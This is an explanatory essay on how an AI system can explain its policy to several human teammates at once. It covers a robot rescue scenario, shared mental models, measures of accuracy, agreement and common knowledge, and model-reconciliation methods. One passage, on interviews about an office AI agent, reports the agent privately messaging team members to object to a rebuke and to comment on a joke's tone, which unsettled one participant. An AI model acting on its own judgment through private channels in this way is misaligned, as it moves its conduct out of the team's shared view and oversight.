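# Explaining one AI policy to several human teammates

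## Why several teammates make explanation harder

When an AI system works in a team with several people, each person acts on a prediction of what it will do. Explaining the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, is one way to improve those predictions. With one person, the task is fairly clear, because the explainer can find out what that person gets wrong about the system and correct it. With two people, the same behaviour has to make sense to both, they may be wrong about different things, and they are also trying to predict each other.

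*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives a small example of a robot working in a building after a disaster. The robot is at P1 and has to collect data at P5. It first needs tools from a colleague inside the building, who starts at P10 and can walk to meet it. A commander follows the operation from outside. Both people have an outdated picture of the building. They wrongly think that the passage from P1 to P9 is open and that the passage from P2 to P3 is closed. The colleague also wrongly thinks that nobody can get from P4 to P5.

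Given these beliefs, the best plan looks different to each of them:

| Whose plan | Where the robot gets the tools | How it then reaches P5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot's own | P4, where the colleague comes to meet it | Straight on from P4 |
| The commander's expectation | P10, which the robot reaches through P9 | Through P4 |
| The insider's expectation | P9, where he walks to meet the robot | The long way, by P6, P7 and P8 |

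Suppose everyone acts on their own version of the plan. The insider walks to P9 and waits. The robot goes to P4 and waits. It could not have reached P9 by the direct route anyway, because the passage the insider is counting on is closed. The commander sees the robot heading away from P10 and the insider leaving the spot where she thinks he should stay, so she has reason to suspect two faults when there are none. The tools never change hands, and without them the robot cannot do its survey, even though all three plans aim to get data from P5.

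Sreedharan and colleagues wrote the scenario to demonstrate an algorithm that finds one explanation for both people. They inferred the missed handover from the beliefs they stipulated and did not test it in an experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often real teams fail this way. The scenario does show why correcting one person's beliefs may not be enough. If someone tells the insider only that the way from P4 to P5 is open, he then believes the same things about the building as the commander. Both expect a meeting at P10, but the robot is not going there.

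### Policies, plans and mental models

A policy covers every situation the system might meet. A plan is the sequence of actions that the policy yields from one starting point. Sreedharan and colleagues write a planning problem as a triple M = ⟨D, I, G⟩. D lists the facts that can hold and the actions available, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. I is the starting state and G is the goal. A plan a₁, …, aₙ leads from I to a state in which G holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and the optimal plan has the lowest cost.

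The three parties in the rescue scenario have the same G and the same actions. They differ only in I, specifically in which passages are open at the start, which is enough to produce three different optimal plans. Asking everyone whether they agreed on the goal would not have revealed the problem.

A person's mental model of an AI system is their beliefs about its goals, abilities and surroundings, which they use to predict its actions. Psychologists use the term more broadly. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US national science academies, applies it to a team member's organised information about the whole situation, which lets them anticipate how the task will develop. A shared mental model is the overlap between members' mental models of the task and of each other. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) divides that overlap into four parts: the task, the equipment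 (including how the AI works), the team members' knowledge and skills, and how they interact, such as who does what.

Teammates' understanding need not overlap completely. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that a team of specialists depends on people knowing different things, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. The commander needs to know where the tools change hands, but not how they work. The overlap can also include mistakes, as it does in the rescue scenario, where both people are wrong about the same two passages.

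The National Academies committee defines an explanation as information about the rationale behind an action or decision, usually given afterwards and intended to improve the listener's mental model of that rationale. Sreedharan and colleagues use a narrower definition that a computer can check, in which an explanation is a set of changes to a person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model too.

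That narrower kind of explanation accounts for only one plan. Once the insider and the commander know the true state of the passages, they can see why P4 is the place to meet. If another corridor collapses the next day and the robot starts from P7, they have to predict a new plan, and the earlier corrections help only as far as the same facts still matter. To predict what the robot will do across situations, they need to know something about its policy, such as that it always takes the shortest open route and cannot clear rubble.

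Much of the work on explainable AI concerns single decisions. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells a user what would have had to be different for the system to give another answer. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reports that users usually get one such explanation for one prediction, without regard to similar cases. Grouping similar cases under a common explanation made people modestly better at predicting the system's outputs, but the study tested individual users, not teams. Questions about how a system works in general need a different kind of answer, and *The explanation dialogues* (2025) lists rules, decision trees and descriptions of which features matter most.

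Robotics researchers have also tried to teach people an entire policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports a user study in which learners explained the material to themselves and worked with deliberately faulty examples. These aids seemed to help people retain the policy, though the paper calls this only a trend. More complex policies were harder to learn.

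Understanding a policy is also different from being able to predict it. If the robot sends a full account of its reasoning after the missed handover, the insider may follow every step and accept that P4 was the right place, but he was still standing at P9 when the handover was due. Conversely, someone who has watched the robot for a month may predict its behavior well without being able to explain it. The National Academies committee makes a similar distinction when it defines transparency as both understandability and predictability. In its account, explanations cover past behavior, while a live display shows what the system is doing and, ideally, what it will do next. The committee thinks that when time is short, people will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will help mostly by improving the mental models people bring to the next occasion. If a team has a handover to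 make in the next few minutes, an explanation therefore has to arrive early enough to change where people go.

### From one listener to several

The most obvious change with a second listener is that prior beliefs differ. The commander already knows that P4 to P5 is passable, but the insider does not. An explanation written for the commander would leave this out, and the insider would still expect the longer route. Sreedharan and colleagues add that explanations worked out separately for each person may be inconsistent with one another, which could confuse a team and make its members lose trust in the robot. They base this argument on psychological research on human teams and did not test it on people.

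Teammates also have different roles, so they need different parts of the policy and have different amounts of attention to spare. The insider has to know which way to walk. The commander is usually busy running the operation, and Sreedharan and colleagues think the robot should not report every changed passage to her. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague, perhaps more technically to the colleague. Explanation is harder in a team because people who have heard different explanations then have to act on them together.

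People also see different parts of the scene. The commander has a map that may have been accurate before the collapse, while the insider sees what is in front of him. Something similar happens in offices. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their group chats and shared documents. The agent could also exchange private messages with individuals, and its developers prevented it from using those conversations in the group. Two members of one team could therefore see quite different samples of its behaviour and expect different things from it next.

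Finally, teammates have to predict one another as well as the AI, and these predictions depend on each other. The commander expects the insider to stay at P10 because she expects the robot to go there. Suppose she learns the robot's real plan and he does not. She now predicts the robot correctly, but she will be wrong about the insider if she assumes he knows the plan too. To count on a handover at P4, she needs to know what he expects, and he needs to know what she expects in case she sends new orders. A team of n people has to make n predictions of the AI and n(n − 1) predictions of one another, so a team of two makes two of each, while a team of nine makes 9 and 72.

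*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) summarises behavioural research in which all-human teams coordinated better when their members could account for each other's intentions, beliefs and behaviour. An AI teammate is one more member to account for, and the human members have less information about it than about each other.

The best evidence so far on how much real teams diverge is qualitative. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams that used the agent, and found no single mental model of what it was or how people should relate to it. Some called it a teammate and others insisted it was a tool, and even people who used the same word expected different things from it. People also reacted in opposite ways to the same kind of behaviour. One participant was impressed when the agent wrote privately to an engineering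 lead to object to a public rebuke, while another was "freaked" out when it wrote privately to someone about the tone of a sarcastic joke. It was also unclear whose instructions counted, and one participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

The interviews record people's own accounts of how they saw the agent. The company was studying its own technology, though the interviewers had no part in building it. Nobody asked two members of the same team to predict the agent's next action and compared their answers. The interviews make it plausible that teammates' predictions differ, but they don't measure by how much.

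Lindley and colleagues came closer to observing a disagreement as it happened. They followed four members of a small scientific team who used AI agents for data analysis. The agent asked the team structured questions before starting work, and once three people gave three different answers to the same question. In a second team, which did machine-learning research, members said everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or next steps. These differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting. Both teams disagreed more about the work itself than about the AI's policy, but an agent that acts on one of three answers will still surprise the two people who gave the others.

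### Where the subject comes from

Four research traditions that began with other questions contribute to this problem. The oldest is the psychology of teams. According to the National Academies review, researchers have studied military teams, submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions in the field since the 1950s and 1960s. The idea of a shared mental model developed in this literature. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues drew that work together in 1993, and later studies repeatedly linked shared mental models to coordination and performance. The National Academies committee holds that a human-AI team will do better than people or AI alone only if, among other things, the people can understand and predict what the AI does.

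In AI research, a conventional planner searches for the best plan in its own model of the world. A human-aware planner also represents what people believe about the world, and either behaves as they expect or changes their expectations by explaining itself. The rescue scenario comes from research on human-aware planning. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book in the same field that grew out of work at Arizona State University, starts from the premise that whether an explanation is comprehensible depends on the mental state of the person who receives it.

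Machine teaching is a different method, which Zhu described in one of its founding papers as the inverse of machine learning. The teacher already knows the rule and looks for examples from which a learner will infer it. When the rule is a robot's policy and the learner is a person, the examples are demonstrations of what the robot does. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) cites this literature, and the recent work on erroneous examples is related to it.

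*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) raises a question from human-computer interaction, "explainable to whom?", and argues that designers cannot judge an explanation without knowing who will use it and in what social setting. In a team, that setting includes the other teammates who hear the explanation.

Most experiments have paired one person with one AI system. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams, from a search that ran to April 2025. Some papers tested more than one kind of team, so the review counted 58 team make-ups. Of these, 34 had one human with one AI, only 7 had two humans with one AI, and 6 had more than three humans with one AI. The review covers teaming in general, so experiments that tested an explanation on several people can only be some of the few with more than one human. *Cognitive Spillover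 in Human-AI Teams* (2024) likewise describes most of the field as studies of pairs.

Many explanation methods are also never tested with users. *The explanation dialogues* cites a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues, in which 20% of explanation methods had been evaluated in user studies.

One exception is *Better Together?* (2024), which compared 8 focus groups with 12 individual interviews. All the participants were AI novices, and they used the same modular explanation to discuss public AI systems. Individuals used it to focus their thinking, and it often changed their decisions or made them more confident. In groups, it helped people build a shared understanding and gave them material for argument, although some groups failed to work together productively. The participants evaluated a system and its deployment but did not have to act alongside it.

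## What it means for a policy to be consistent with several people's expectations

An AI system's policy can fit a team's expectations in four ways. Every person may predict the system correctly. They may all predict the same thing, right or wrong. Each may be right in the situations where their own job depends on the system, even if they are wrong elsewhere. And each may know what the others expect. A team can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so an explanation that improves one of them may not prevent a failed handover.

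*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews how psychologists score a team's shared mental model. It reports that most researchers prefer to score the expectations a mental model produces, because they think those expectations are what help a team perform. This is convenient here because expectations are much easier to compare than whole mental models.

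### Four conditions and their formulas

Let p(s) be the fraction of the time that situation s comes up. In situation s, the policy chooses action π(s), and person i predicts it will choose fᵢ(s). The expression 1{x = y} equals 1 when x and y are the same and 0 otherwise.

| Condition | Formula | Fully met when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Aᵢ = Σ p(s) · 1{fᵢ(s) = π(s)} | Aᵢ = 1 for every person |
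| Agreement | Gᵢⱼ = Σ p(s) · 1{fᵢ(s) = fⱼ(s)} | Gᵢⱼ = 1 for every pair |
| Role-weighted accuracy | Rᵢ = Σ wᵢ(s) · 1{fᵢ(s) = π(s)} | Rᵢ = 1 for every person |
| Common knowledge of a fact φ | Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and … | Every term is true |

The weight wᵢ(s) reflects how much a wrong prediction in situation s would harm person i. One way to set it is to multiply the situation's frequency by the harm a mistake there would cause, then rescale so that each person's weights add up to 1. Eφ means that everyone knows φ, EEφ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

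Measuring the accuracy of people's expectations requires a correct answer to compare them with. In research on human teams this can be hard to find, and Andrews and colleagues describe two substitutes, a theoretically ideal model of the task and the judgement of a trained expert. With an AI system, the researcher can often run the policy and see what it does. The correct answer is less clear if the policy is partly random. If a robot picks between two equally good corridors at random, nobody has more than a 50% chance of predicting its choice, although two people who both say "left" every time agree perfectly with each other.

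Agreement among teammates does not show that their expectations are correct. Nancy Cooke and colleagues wrote in 2000, in a passage that Andrews and colleagues quote, that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". This happens to the insider and the commander when a partial correction leaves them both expecting P10.

Some researchers nonetheless define a shared mental model by agreement alone. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues did so in 2010, because measuring accuracy doesn't necessarily involve comparing teammates. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled earlier studies to ask how researchers should measure shared mental models, and left out any that did not compare members' models with each other. Defining a shared model by agreement makes sense for conventions, such as passing on the right in a corridor, which is correct because everyone does it. But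 Andrews and colleagues point out that much of an AI system's behaviour is fixed, and where it is, people have to adopt the correct set of expectations. For example, the insider and the commander can't make P10 the meeting place by agreeing on it.

People who are always right always agree, because each situation has only one right answer. More generally, two people with accuracies Aᵢ and Aⱼ must agree in at least Aᵢ + Aⱼ − 1 of situations. Two people who are each right 95% of the time therefore agree at least 90% of the time, but two who are each right 60% of the time may agree only 20% of the time.

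Role-weighted accuracy allows for specialists. Andrews and colleagues call the nearest existing measure heterogeneous accuracy, which tests each member only on knowledge for their own role and so gives everything else a weight of zero. They also describe the opposite measure, inter-positional accuracy, which tests members on each other's roles. In *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues similarly argue that some parts of a team's mental model matter more for performance than others, depending on the circumstances. Andrews and colleagues find measures of specialised knowledge appealing in theory but less common in the literature than plain similarity and accuracy.

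The weights should reflect how much harm a wrong prediction would do, as well as how often the situation arises. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 conference workshop, give the example of someone who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave out. That person may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. If protecting those files is their job, they could predict nearly everything else the agent does and still have a low role-weighted score.

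Common knowledge is a different kind of condition, and the other three don't produce it. Suppose the robot sends the commander and the insider separate, private and correct messages that it will be at P4. Both now correctly predict where it will be, they agree, and each is right about the thing their job depends on. But the commander doesn't know that the insider got a message, so she may radio him to stay at P10, or send somebody else to P4 to cover for him.

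Suppose the robot then tells her that he has read it. She now knows what he expects, but he doesn't know that she knows, so he may wait for her permission before he leaves. The robot could tell him privately that she knows, but then she wouldn't know that he had been told. If they both hear an announcement together, and each is aware that the other is listening, no further messages are needed.

Knowing what others expect doesn't require agreeing with them. If the commander knows that the insider is mistakenly heading for P9, she can use that knowledge to correct him. Public information also isn't always common knowledge. A shared screen with an out-of-date map could lead both people to expect P10 and to be sure that the other does too. They would have a common belief but not common knowledge, because a false belief can't be knowledge.

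No test can check an endless series of statements, but a researcher can check the first step by asking person i what person j will predict the AI does in each situation s. If gᵢⱼ(s) is i's answer, then Mᵢⱼ = Σ p(s) · 1{gᵢⱼ(s) = fⱼ(s)} is the proportion of situations in which i is right about j's expectation. Mᵢⱼ can be high even when j's expectation of the AI is wrong.

### Ten situations and two errors each

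In every row below, two people each predict the AI correctly in eight of ten equally frequent situations. The rows differ only in which situations each person gets wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Both right | They agree | At least one right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same two situations, same wrong predictions | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Same two situations, different wrong predictions | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One situation in common, same wrong prediction there | 7 | 8 | 9 |
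| No situation in common | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Both people are right in six to eight of the ten situations. They make four errors in total, which can affect at most four situations, so both are right in at least six. They can't both be right in more than eight because each person is right in only eight. In the top row, they agree in all ten situations but are both wrong in two of them.

The range widens as the team grows. Three people with two errors each make six errors, so all three are right in four to eight of the ten situations. Five people make ten errors, which could fall one in each situation, so there may be none in which all five are right. In general, the proportion of situations in which all n people are right is at least A₁ + … + Aₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the lowest individual accuracy. If errors are independent, the proportion is the product of the individual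 accuracies. For people who are each right 80% of the time, that is 64% for two, 51% for three and 33% for five.

Errors in real teams are unlikely to be independent. People who read the same poor explanation will tend to make the same mistakes, while people who have seen different parts of the AI's behaviour will tend to make different ones. To distinguish these cases, a study has to compare people's answers situation by situation, because individual scores and their average don't show whether the mistakes were the same.

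If people can't talk before they act, scattered errors are worse than shared ones, because somebody is wrong in four situations instead of two. If they can talk, scattered errors have an advantage, since all four show up as disagreements and in each case one of the two people has the right answer. Talking doesn't reveal shared errors when both people name the same wrong place and are reassured by agreeing.

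Now suppose that the AI hands something over in only two of the ten situations, 9 and 10, and that neither person's work depends on the AI in the other eight. In one team, Ana is wrong about situations 1 and 2, and Ben is wrong about 3 and 4. They are both right in only six situations, but those six include both handovers. In another team, Cara and Dev make the same wrong predictions about 9 and 10. They agree in all ten situations and are both right in eight, so they score higher than Ana and Ben on agreement and joint accuracy, but they miss both handovers.

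Ana's errors are harmless because she would do the same thing whether or not she predicted situations 1 and 2 correctly, and because nobody else is relying on her to know. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Ana alone collects in situation 9 and Ben alone collects in situation 10. Ana could then be wrong about 10, and Ben about 9, without spoiling either handover. But if Ana's job includes stepping in when Ben's handover fails, and she predicts situation 10 wrongly, she may cross the building to help him when he doesn't need it. In that case, situation 10 should have had a positive weight for her.

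### The average and the worst-off person

Andrews and colleagues report that researchers usually combine team members' individual scores by taking some kind of average. Suppose four people in one team are right about the AI in nine, nine, nine and three of the ten situations, while everyone in another team is right in seven. The first team has the higher average, 7.5 against 7, but one of its members is usually wrong.

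The average is the better guide if each person works with the AI separately and the harm from their mistakes adds up. If one person's mistake can stop everyone, as in a chain of handovers, the lowest score is more useful because it is the largest number of situations in which the whole team could be right. That limit is three for the first team and seven for the second.

However, a high lowest score doesn't guarantee that the whole team will be right together. If four people are each wrong in three of the ten situations, their twelve errors could be spread over all ten. The team with the higher lowest score might then never be right together, while the other team might be right together three times. If the job needs several people to be right at once, the most direct measure is how often everyone who has to act on what the AI does predicts it correctly, counting only the situations where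 somebody has to act.

In some jobs, only one teammate needs to predict correctly, for example when a lookout can warn the others. Andrews and colleagues describe a measure for this called knowledge distribution, the degree to which each important piece of information is known to at least one teammate. By that measure, the bottom row of the table, where the two people share no errors, is the best of the four.

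The lowest score is also sensitive to chance. Suppose four people each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and their answers are independent. On a ten-question test, the chance that at least one of them gets fewer than eight right is about 79%. A team whose members all understand the AI equally well will therefore usually seem to include someone who understands it less. It is worth retesting the lowest scorer before rewriting an explanation for that person.

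### Kinds of inconsistency

An explanation can also be unfaithful to the policy. Suppose the whole team is told that the robot always takes the shortest open route, when it also avoids stairs. Teammates who believe this will agree more with one another, but they will all be wrong wherever the shortest open route has stairs. Let e(s) be the action that the explanation implies in state s. Then someone who takes the explanation literally has an accuracy of Σ p(s) · 1{e(s) = π(s)}, however carefully they read it.

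Andrews and colleagues discuss this risk using Zachary Lipton's distinction between transparent systems, which users can analyse for themselves, and post hoc explanations, which are given after the system has made a decision. Post hoc explanations may oversimplify or make a faulty account sound convincing, and checking them can require the user to work out what the system does, which was the original problem. Using a transparent system avoids some of these problems but takes more effort and experience, and some members of a team may not have time for that effort.

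Two methods of explanation can also lead people to different predictions when neither explanation is false. Suppose one teammate sees a heat map of which parts of an image weighed most in a robot's decision. The map highlights rubble, and the teammate concludes that the robot avoids rubble. Another teammate sees similar cases from the training data and concludes that the robot prefers corridors it has used before. They will disagree about what the robot does when there is rubble in a familiar corridor.

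Narayanan and Feigh studied a related case, with one person and two AI agents, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025). Participants had to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Each agent suggested a location for one of the two resources and condensed the same information about flooding and no-go areas into a map. In one condition, the two maps were identical, and both were wrong in six of the twelve tasks. In the other, the agents took turns supplying a wrong map in six tasks, so the maps conflicted. The identical maps looked more consistent, but when they were wrong, participants had no correct map to turn to. When the agents conflicted, participants who had learned beforehand how the agents could differ judged the agents' relative competence more accurately. If two people each saw one of the conflicting maps, the inconsistency would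 be between teammates instead of between one person's sources.

Finally, people's expectations can become inconsistent over time. If developers change the policy on Tuesday, someone who learned it perfectly on Monday may disagree with someone who learned it perfectly on Wednesday. Even if the policy stays fixed, people learn about it on different days and from different events. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) describes an earlier study by Gero and colleagues in which people playing a cooperative word-guessing game with an AI tended to revise their mental models after an anomaly. If that holds in teams, a teammate who missed the anomaly would have no reason to revise their mental model.

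Research on human teams suggests that people's sense of sharing a mental model with their team may not follow a typical course. *Tracking individual trajectories of perceived shared mental models* measured this sense over 12 weeks. Some people's ratings stayed high or low throughout, some rose or fell and then settled, and others rose and then fell again. The ratings measure impressions of human teams, so they don't show whether people's predictions of an AI would change in the same ways. But the variation suggests that a single measurement at the end of a project would be a poor summary.

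### How researchers measure expectations

Researchers have not settled on a method for studying people's mental models of AI. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that the choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the habits of a research community than on theory. Some studies were designed to evaluate one particular system, others to learn how ordinary people think a whole class of systems works. The workshop proposal by Sanchez and colleagues lists interviews, thinking aloud, teaching the system back to someone, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

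The most direct way to measure the accuracy of a person's expectations is to show them a situation and ask what the AI will do next. If every teammate answers the same questions separately, their answers also show how much they agree, and weighting the questions by role gives role-weighted accuracy. Asking each teammate what a named colleague will answer measures the first step towards common knowledge.

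Prediction tests cover only the situations the researcher thought of, a weakness Andrews and colleagues see in every attempt to measure a mental model. Ten ordinary coding tasks, for example, would not reveal a false belief about .gitignore. Someone can also predict correctly for the wrong reason and then go wrong in an unfamiliar case. The questions themselves can change the person's mental model by drawing attention to things they had not considered. When there are few possible actions, some agreement is due to chance, since two people guessing at random between left and right will agree half the time on average.

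It also matters whether researchers ask for people's judgements before or after they see the AI's. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people each decide, with one AI adviser, whether to land a probe on Mars. As a crude measure of shared awareness, they recorded how often a person's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's, matched it. People who had no information about conditions such as dust storms agreed with the AI roughly 60–85% of the time, and people who had it agreed roughly 80–95% of the time. After the AI revealed its answer, average agreement was about 90% at every level of information. People with less information had changed more of their answers to match, so the final decisions alone would not have shown the difference in understanding.

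The AI in that experiment was always right, so agreeing with it was the same as being correct, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI could be wrong, a good teammate would sometimes predict that it was about to make a mistake and disagree with it. That would count as high accuracy about the policy but low agreement with the AI's advice.

Some researchers avoid the problems of self-report by inferring expectations from behaviour. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* argues that records of play in a game can reveal more about players' mental models than the players report, and notes that Bansal and colleagues used performance to indicate how accurate people's mental models were. But Andrews and colleagues warn that workload, stress and fatigue also affect behaviour. For example, the insider may be late to P4 because he didn't expect the robot there,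 or because he is carrying something heavy.

Concept maps are a less direct way to elicit mental models. A participant arranges the main ideas in a task and draws links between them. In a common variant, the participant rates how closely each pair of concepts is related, which takes 105 ratings for fifteen concepts. An algorithm called Pathfinder then turns the ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of other links connects them more closely. The researcher counts the links that two teammates share, or compares each network with an expert's. Andrews and colleagues describe such conceptual methods as the most common way of eliciting mental models.

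These networks can show how people organise their knowledge of the whole task, including parts that a short prediction test would not reach, but they don't usually contain a prediction. The insider and the commander could both link "closed passage" to "detour" and still disagree about which passage is closed, and so about where the robot will go. A learned policy also has no concept map to compare with the teammates' maps. Andrews and colleagues think such methods may suit AI systems built on logical databases but not others, and they consider direct questions about the task and team the easiest to put to both people and machines.

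A freeze-and-ask test stops a simulation partway through and questions people about what is going on. The best-known version is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Endsley distinguishes between perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A question about the AI's next action tests projection. If the researcher stops the simulation for everyone at the same moment and keeps them from talking, the answers show how far their expectations differ at that point in the task. But a wrong answer may come from a lapse of attention rather than a wrong idea of the policy. Someone who knows the robot's rule can still mispredict its next action if they haven't noticed that a door is shut. Frequent stops also interfere with the work.

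Researchers can instead question the team as a group. Andrews and colleagues report that Cooke favours this approach, but they found little research that uses it. The members agree on one answer to each question, so the answers reflect the personalities and leadership that also shape the team's work. This is a sensible test for a team that can confer before acting. But it hides differences that matter when members are in separate places, because it replaces each member's own prediction with a shared one.

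Questionnaires ask people how well they think they understand the AI or each other. Psychologists call the latter perceived mutual understanding. Questionnaires are cheap and quick to repeat, and *Sharing time and goals in dyads* describes a 2022 measure of perceived sharedness that has made it easier to test whether pairs feel more alike the longer they work together. But people can feel understood and still be wrong about what a colleague expects. In the case of the out-of-date shared map, both people would give high ratings.

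Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, combined several of these methods in a dataset of 25 pairs of people, with no AI teammate. One person in each pair, the Guide, had a map with a route on it, and the other, the Follower, had to draw that route on a map without one. They communicated by text. The Guide could see the drawing as it developed in 13 pairs but not in the other 12. The researchers asked for a brief spoken report when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% drawn. After the session, each participant went back through their own actions and labelled what they had been thinking, what they believed their partner intended and how clear the team's goal was. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

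Participants felt more aligned when the Guide could see the drawing. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues used to train models, people marked their partner's intent as understood and aligned for about 66% of actions with a visible drawing and 49% without one. In the held-out sessions, the figures were 71% and 60%. But the finished routes were about equally accurate, at 0.65 with a visible drawing and 0.67 without. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is a good reason not to substitute a feeling of alignment for a prediction test. The labels may also be unreliable, because people looking back may misremember their reasons or invent plausible ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and used the spoken reports and screenshots to reduce the problem.

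They then tested whether six language models could predict each person's next action and the reasoning behind it. Predicting the type of a Guide's next action was trivial, because Guides could only send messages. But when the models had to pick the Guide's reasoning from a list of categories, they were right only 23–33% of the time. The best result for Followers was 70%, from a small model trained on the dataset. An AI system that tries to work out from behaviour alone which teammate has the wrong expectation will therefore probably do better with some roles than others, and it would probably have to ask people in a role like the Guide's what they expect.

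## One explanation for several different mental models

An AI system that knows what each of its teammates believes still has to decide what to tell them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to make that decision for one listener. The method, model reconciliation, looks for the beliefs that make a robot's plan look wrong to a person and corrects as few of them as possible. The same group later extended it to several listeners with different beliefs.

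### Correcting one person's beliefs

The method compares two models of the same planning problem. Mᴿ is the robot's own model and Mᴴ is its estimate of the person's. The robot's plan π is optimal in Mᴿ, but in Mᴴ it may look wasteful or impossible. An explanation E is a set of corrections to Mᴴ. Each one adds or removes a single item, such as a fact about the starting state or a precondition of an action, and each has to agree with Mᴿ. The explanation is complete if

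C(π, Mᴴ + E) = C*(Mᴴ + E)

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in that model. An impossible plan has infinite cost, so the robot's plan must both work and have the lowest cost. Chakraborti and colleagues require optimality because someone who asks "why this plan?" is usually comparing it with another plan they had in mind.

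Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, does a tuck action that also lowers the torso, moves and puts the block down. A newcomer who thinks Fetch can move at any time will see the tuck as a wasted step. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the tuck, because the shortest plan in her model then includes it. She still doesn't know about the torso, but she doesn't need to for this plan.

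To find the smallest explanation, the computer tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, solving a planning problem for each candidate, which can be slow. When Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, increased the number of differences between the two models from three to ten, the search time rose from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one block-stacking problem and from 18.2 seconds to nearly two hours on another. But the explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In four problems from the Rover benchmark, one or two corrections were enough even though the models differed in ten places.

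### Why separate explanations can clash

The obvious approach for a team is to run this search once for each person. The explanations can't contradict each other, because every correction agrees with the robot's model. They can still interfere with each other, because each one contains only part of the truth and depends on one person's other beliefs.

Suppose Eva and Finn work with a robot called Fetch. Eva knows nothing about tucking or the torso. Finn knows that tucking lowers the torso, but not that Fetch has to do either before moving. Fetch tells Eva that moving requires a tucked arm, and tells Finn that moving requires a lowered torso. Both accept the plan. When Eva then hears what Fetch told Finn, she believes that moving requires both a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and that tucking affects only the arm. In her model, the plan she had accepted will fail because it has no separate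 step for lowering the torso.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe the same problem for one person who later learns another true fact. With two listeners, the problem can arise as soon as they compare explanations. Giving both of them Finn's explanation wouldn't work either, because Eva would expect Fetch to lower its torso without tucking. For the same person, several explanations may also tie for smallest, and the search breaks some ties at random, so two people with identical mistakes could hear different reasons for the same plan.

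One remedy is a monotonic explanation, which remains valid whatever other true corrections the person learns. Eva would be told that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. A colleague's explanation only adds more true corrections, so by definition separate monotonic explanations can't invalidate one another. In the 2021 tests, they were one to three corrections longer than the smallest complete explanation in four block-stacking problems, and the same length in eight other problems. They often took much longer to find, and one Rover problem took over an hour instead of 13 seconds.

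Sreedharan and colleagues chose to look for one explanation that works for everybody. The Fetch example shows that the clash they warned of but did not test is logically possible. But a real person in Eva's position might see Fetch's torso go down as it tucks and work out the missing fact for herself.

### Finding one set of corrections for everyone

A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every model in a given set. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set out how to find one for several people:

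1. Merge the people's models. If everyone believes something, mark it as certain. If some people believe it and others don't, mark it as possible. For example, a precondition of an action is certain if it appears in everyone's version of that action, and possible if it appears in only some of them.
2. Build the most permissive model. Include every possible starting fact and every possible effect that makes a fact true. Leave out every possible precondition, every possible goal and every possible effect that makes a fact false.
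3. Build the least permissive model by making the opposite choice each time.
4. Try sets of corrections, smallest first, and apply each set to both models.
5. Stop when the robot's plan is optimal in the most permissive model and executable in the least permissive one.

"Certain" here means only that everyone believes it. It may well be false.

These two checks are enough to cover every teammate. Each teammate's model has at least as many helpful facts as the least permissive model and no more requirements, so a plan that works in the least permissive model works in all of them. If a teammate could see a better plan, that plan would also work in the most permissive model, where reaching the goal is easiest. The search has already checked that the robot's plan is optimal there, so no teammate can see a better one.

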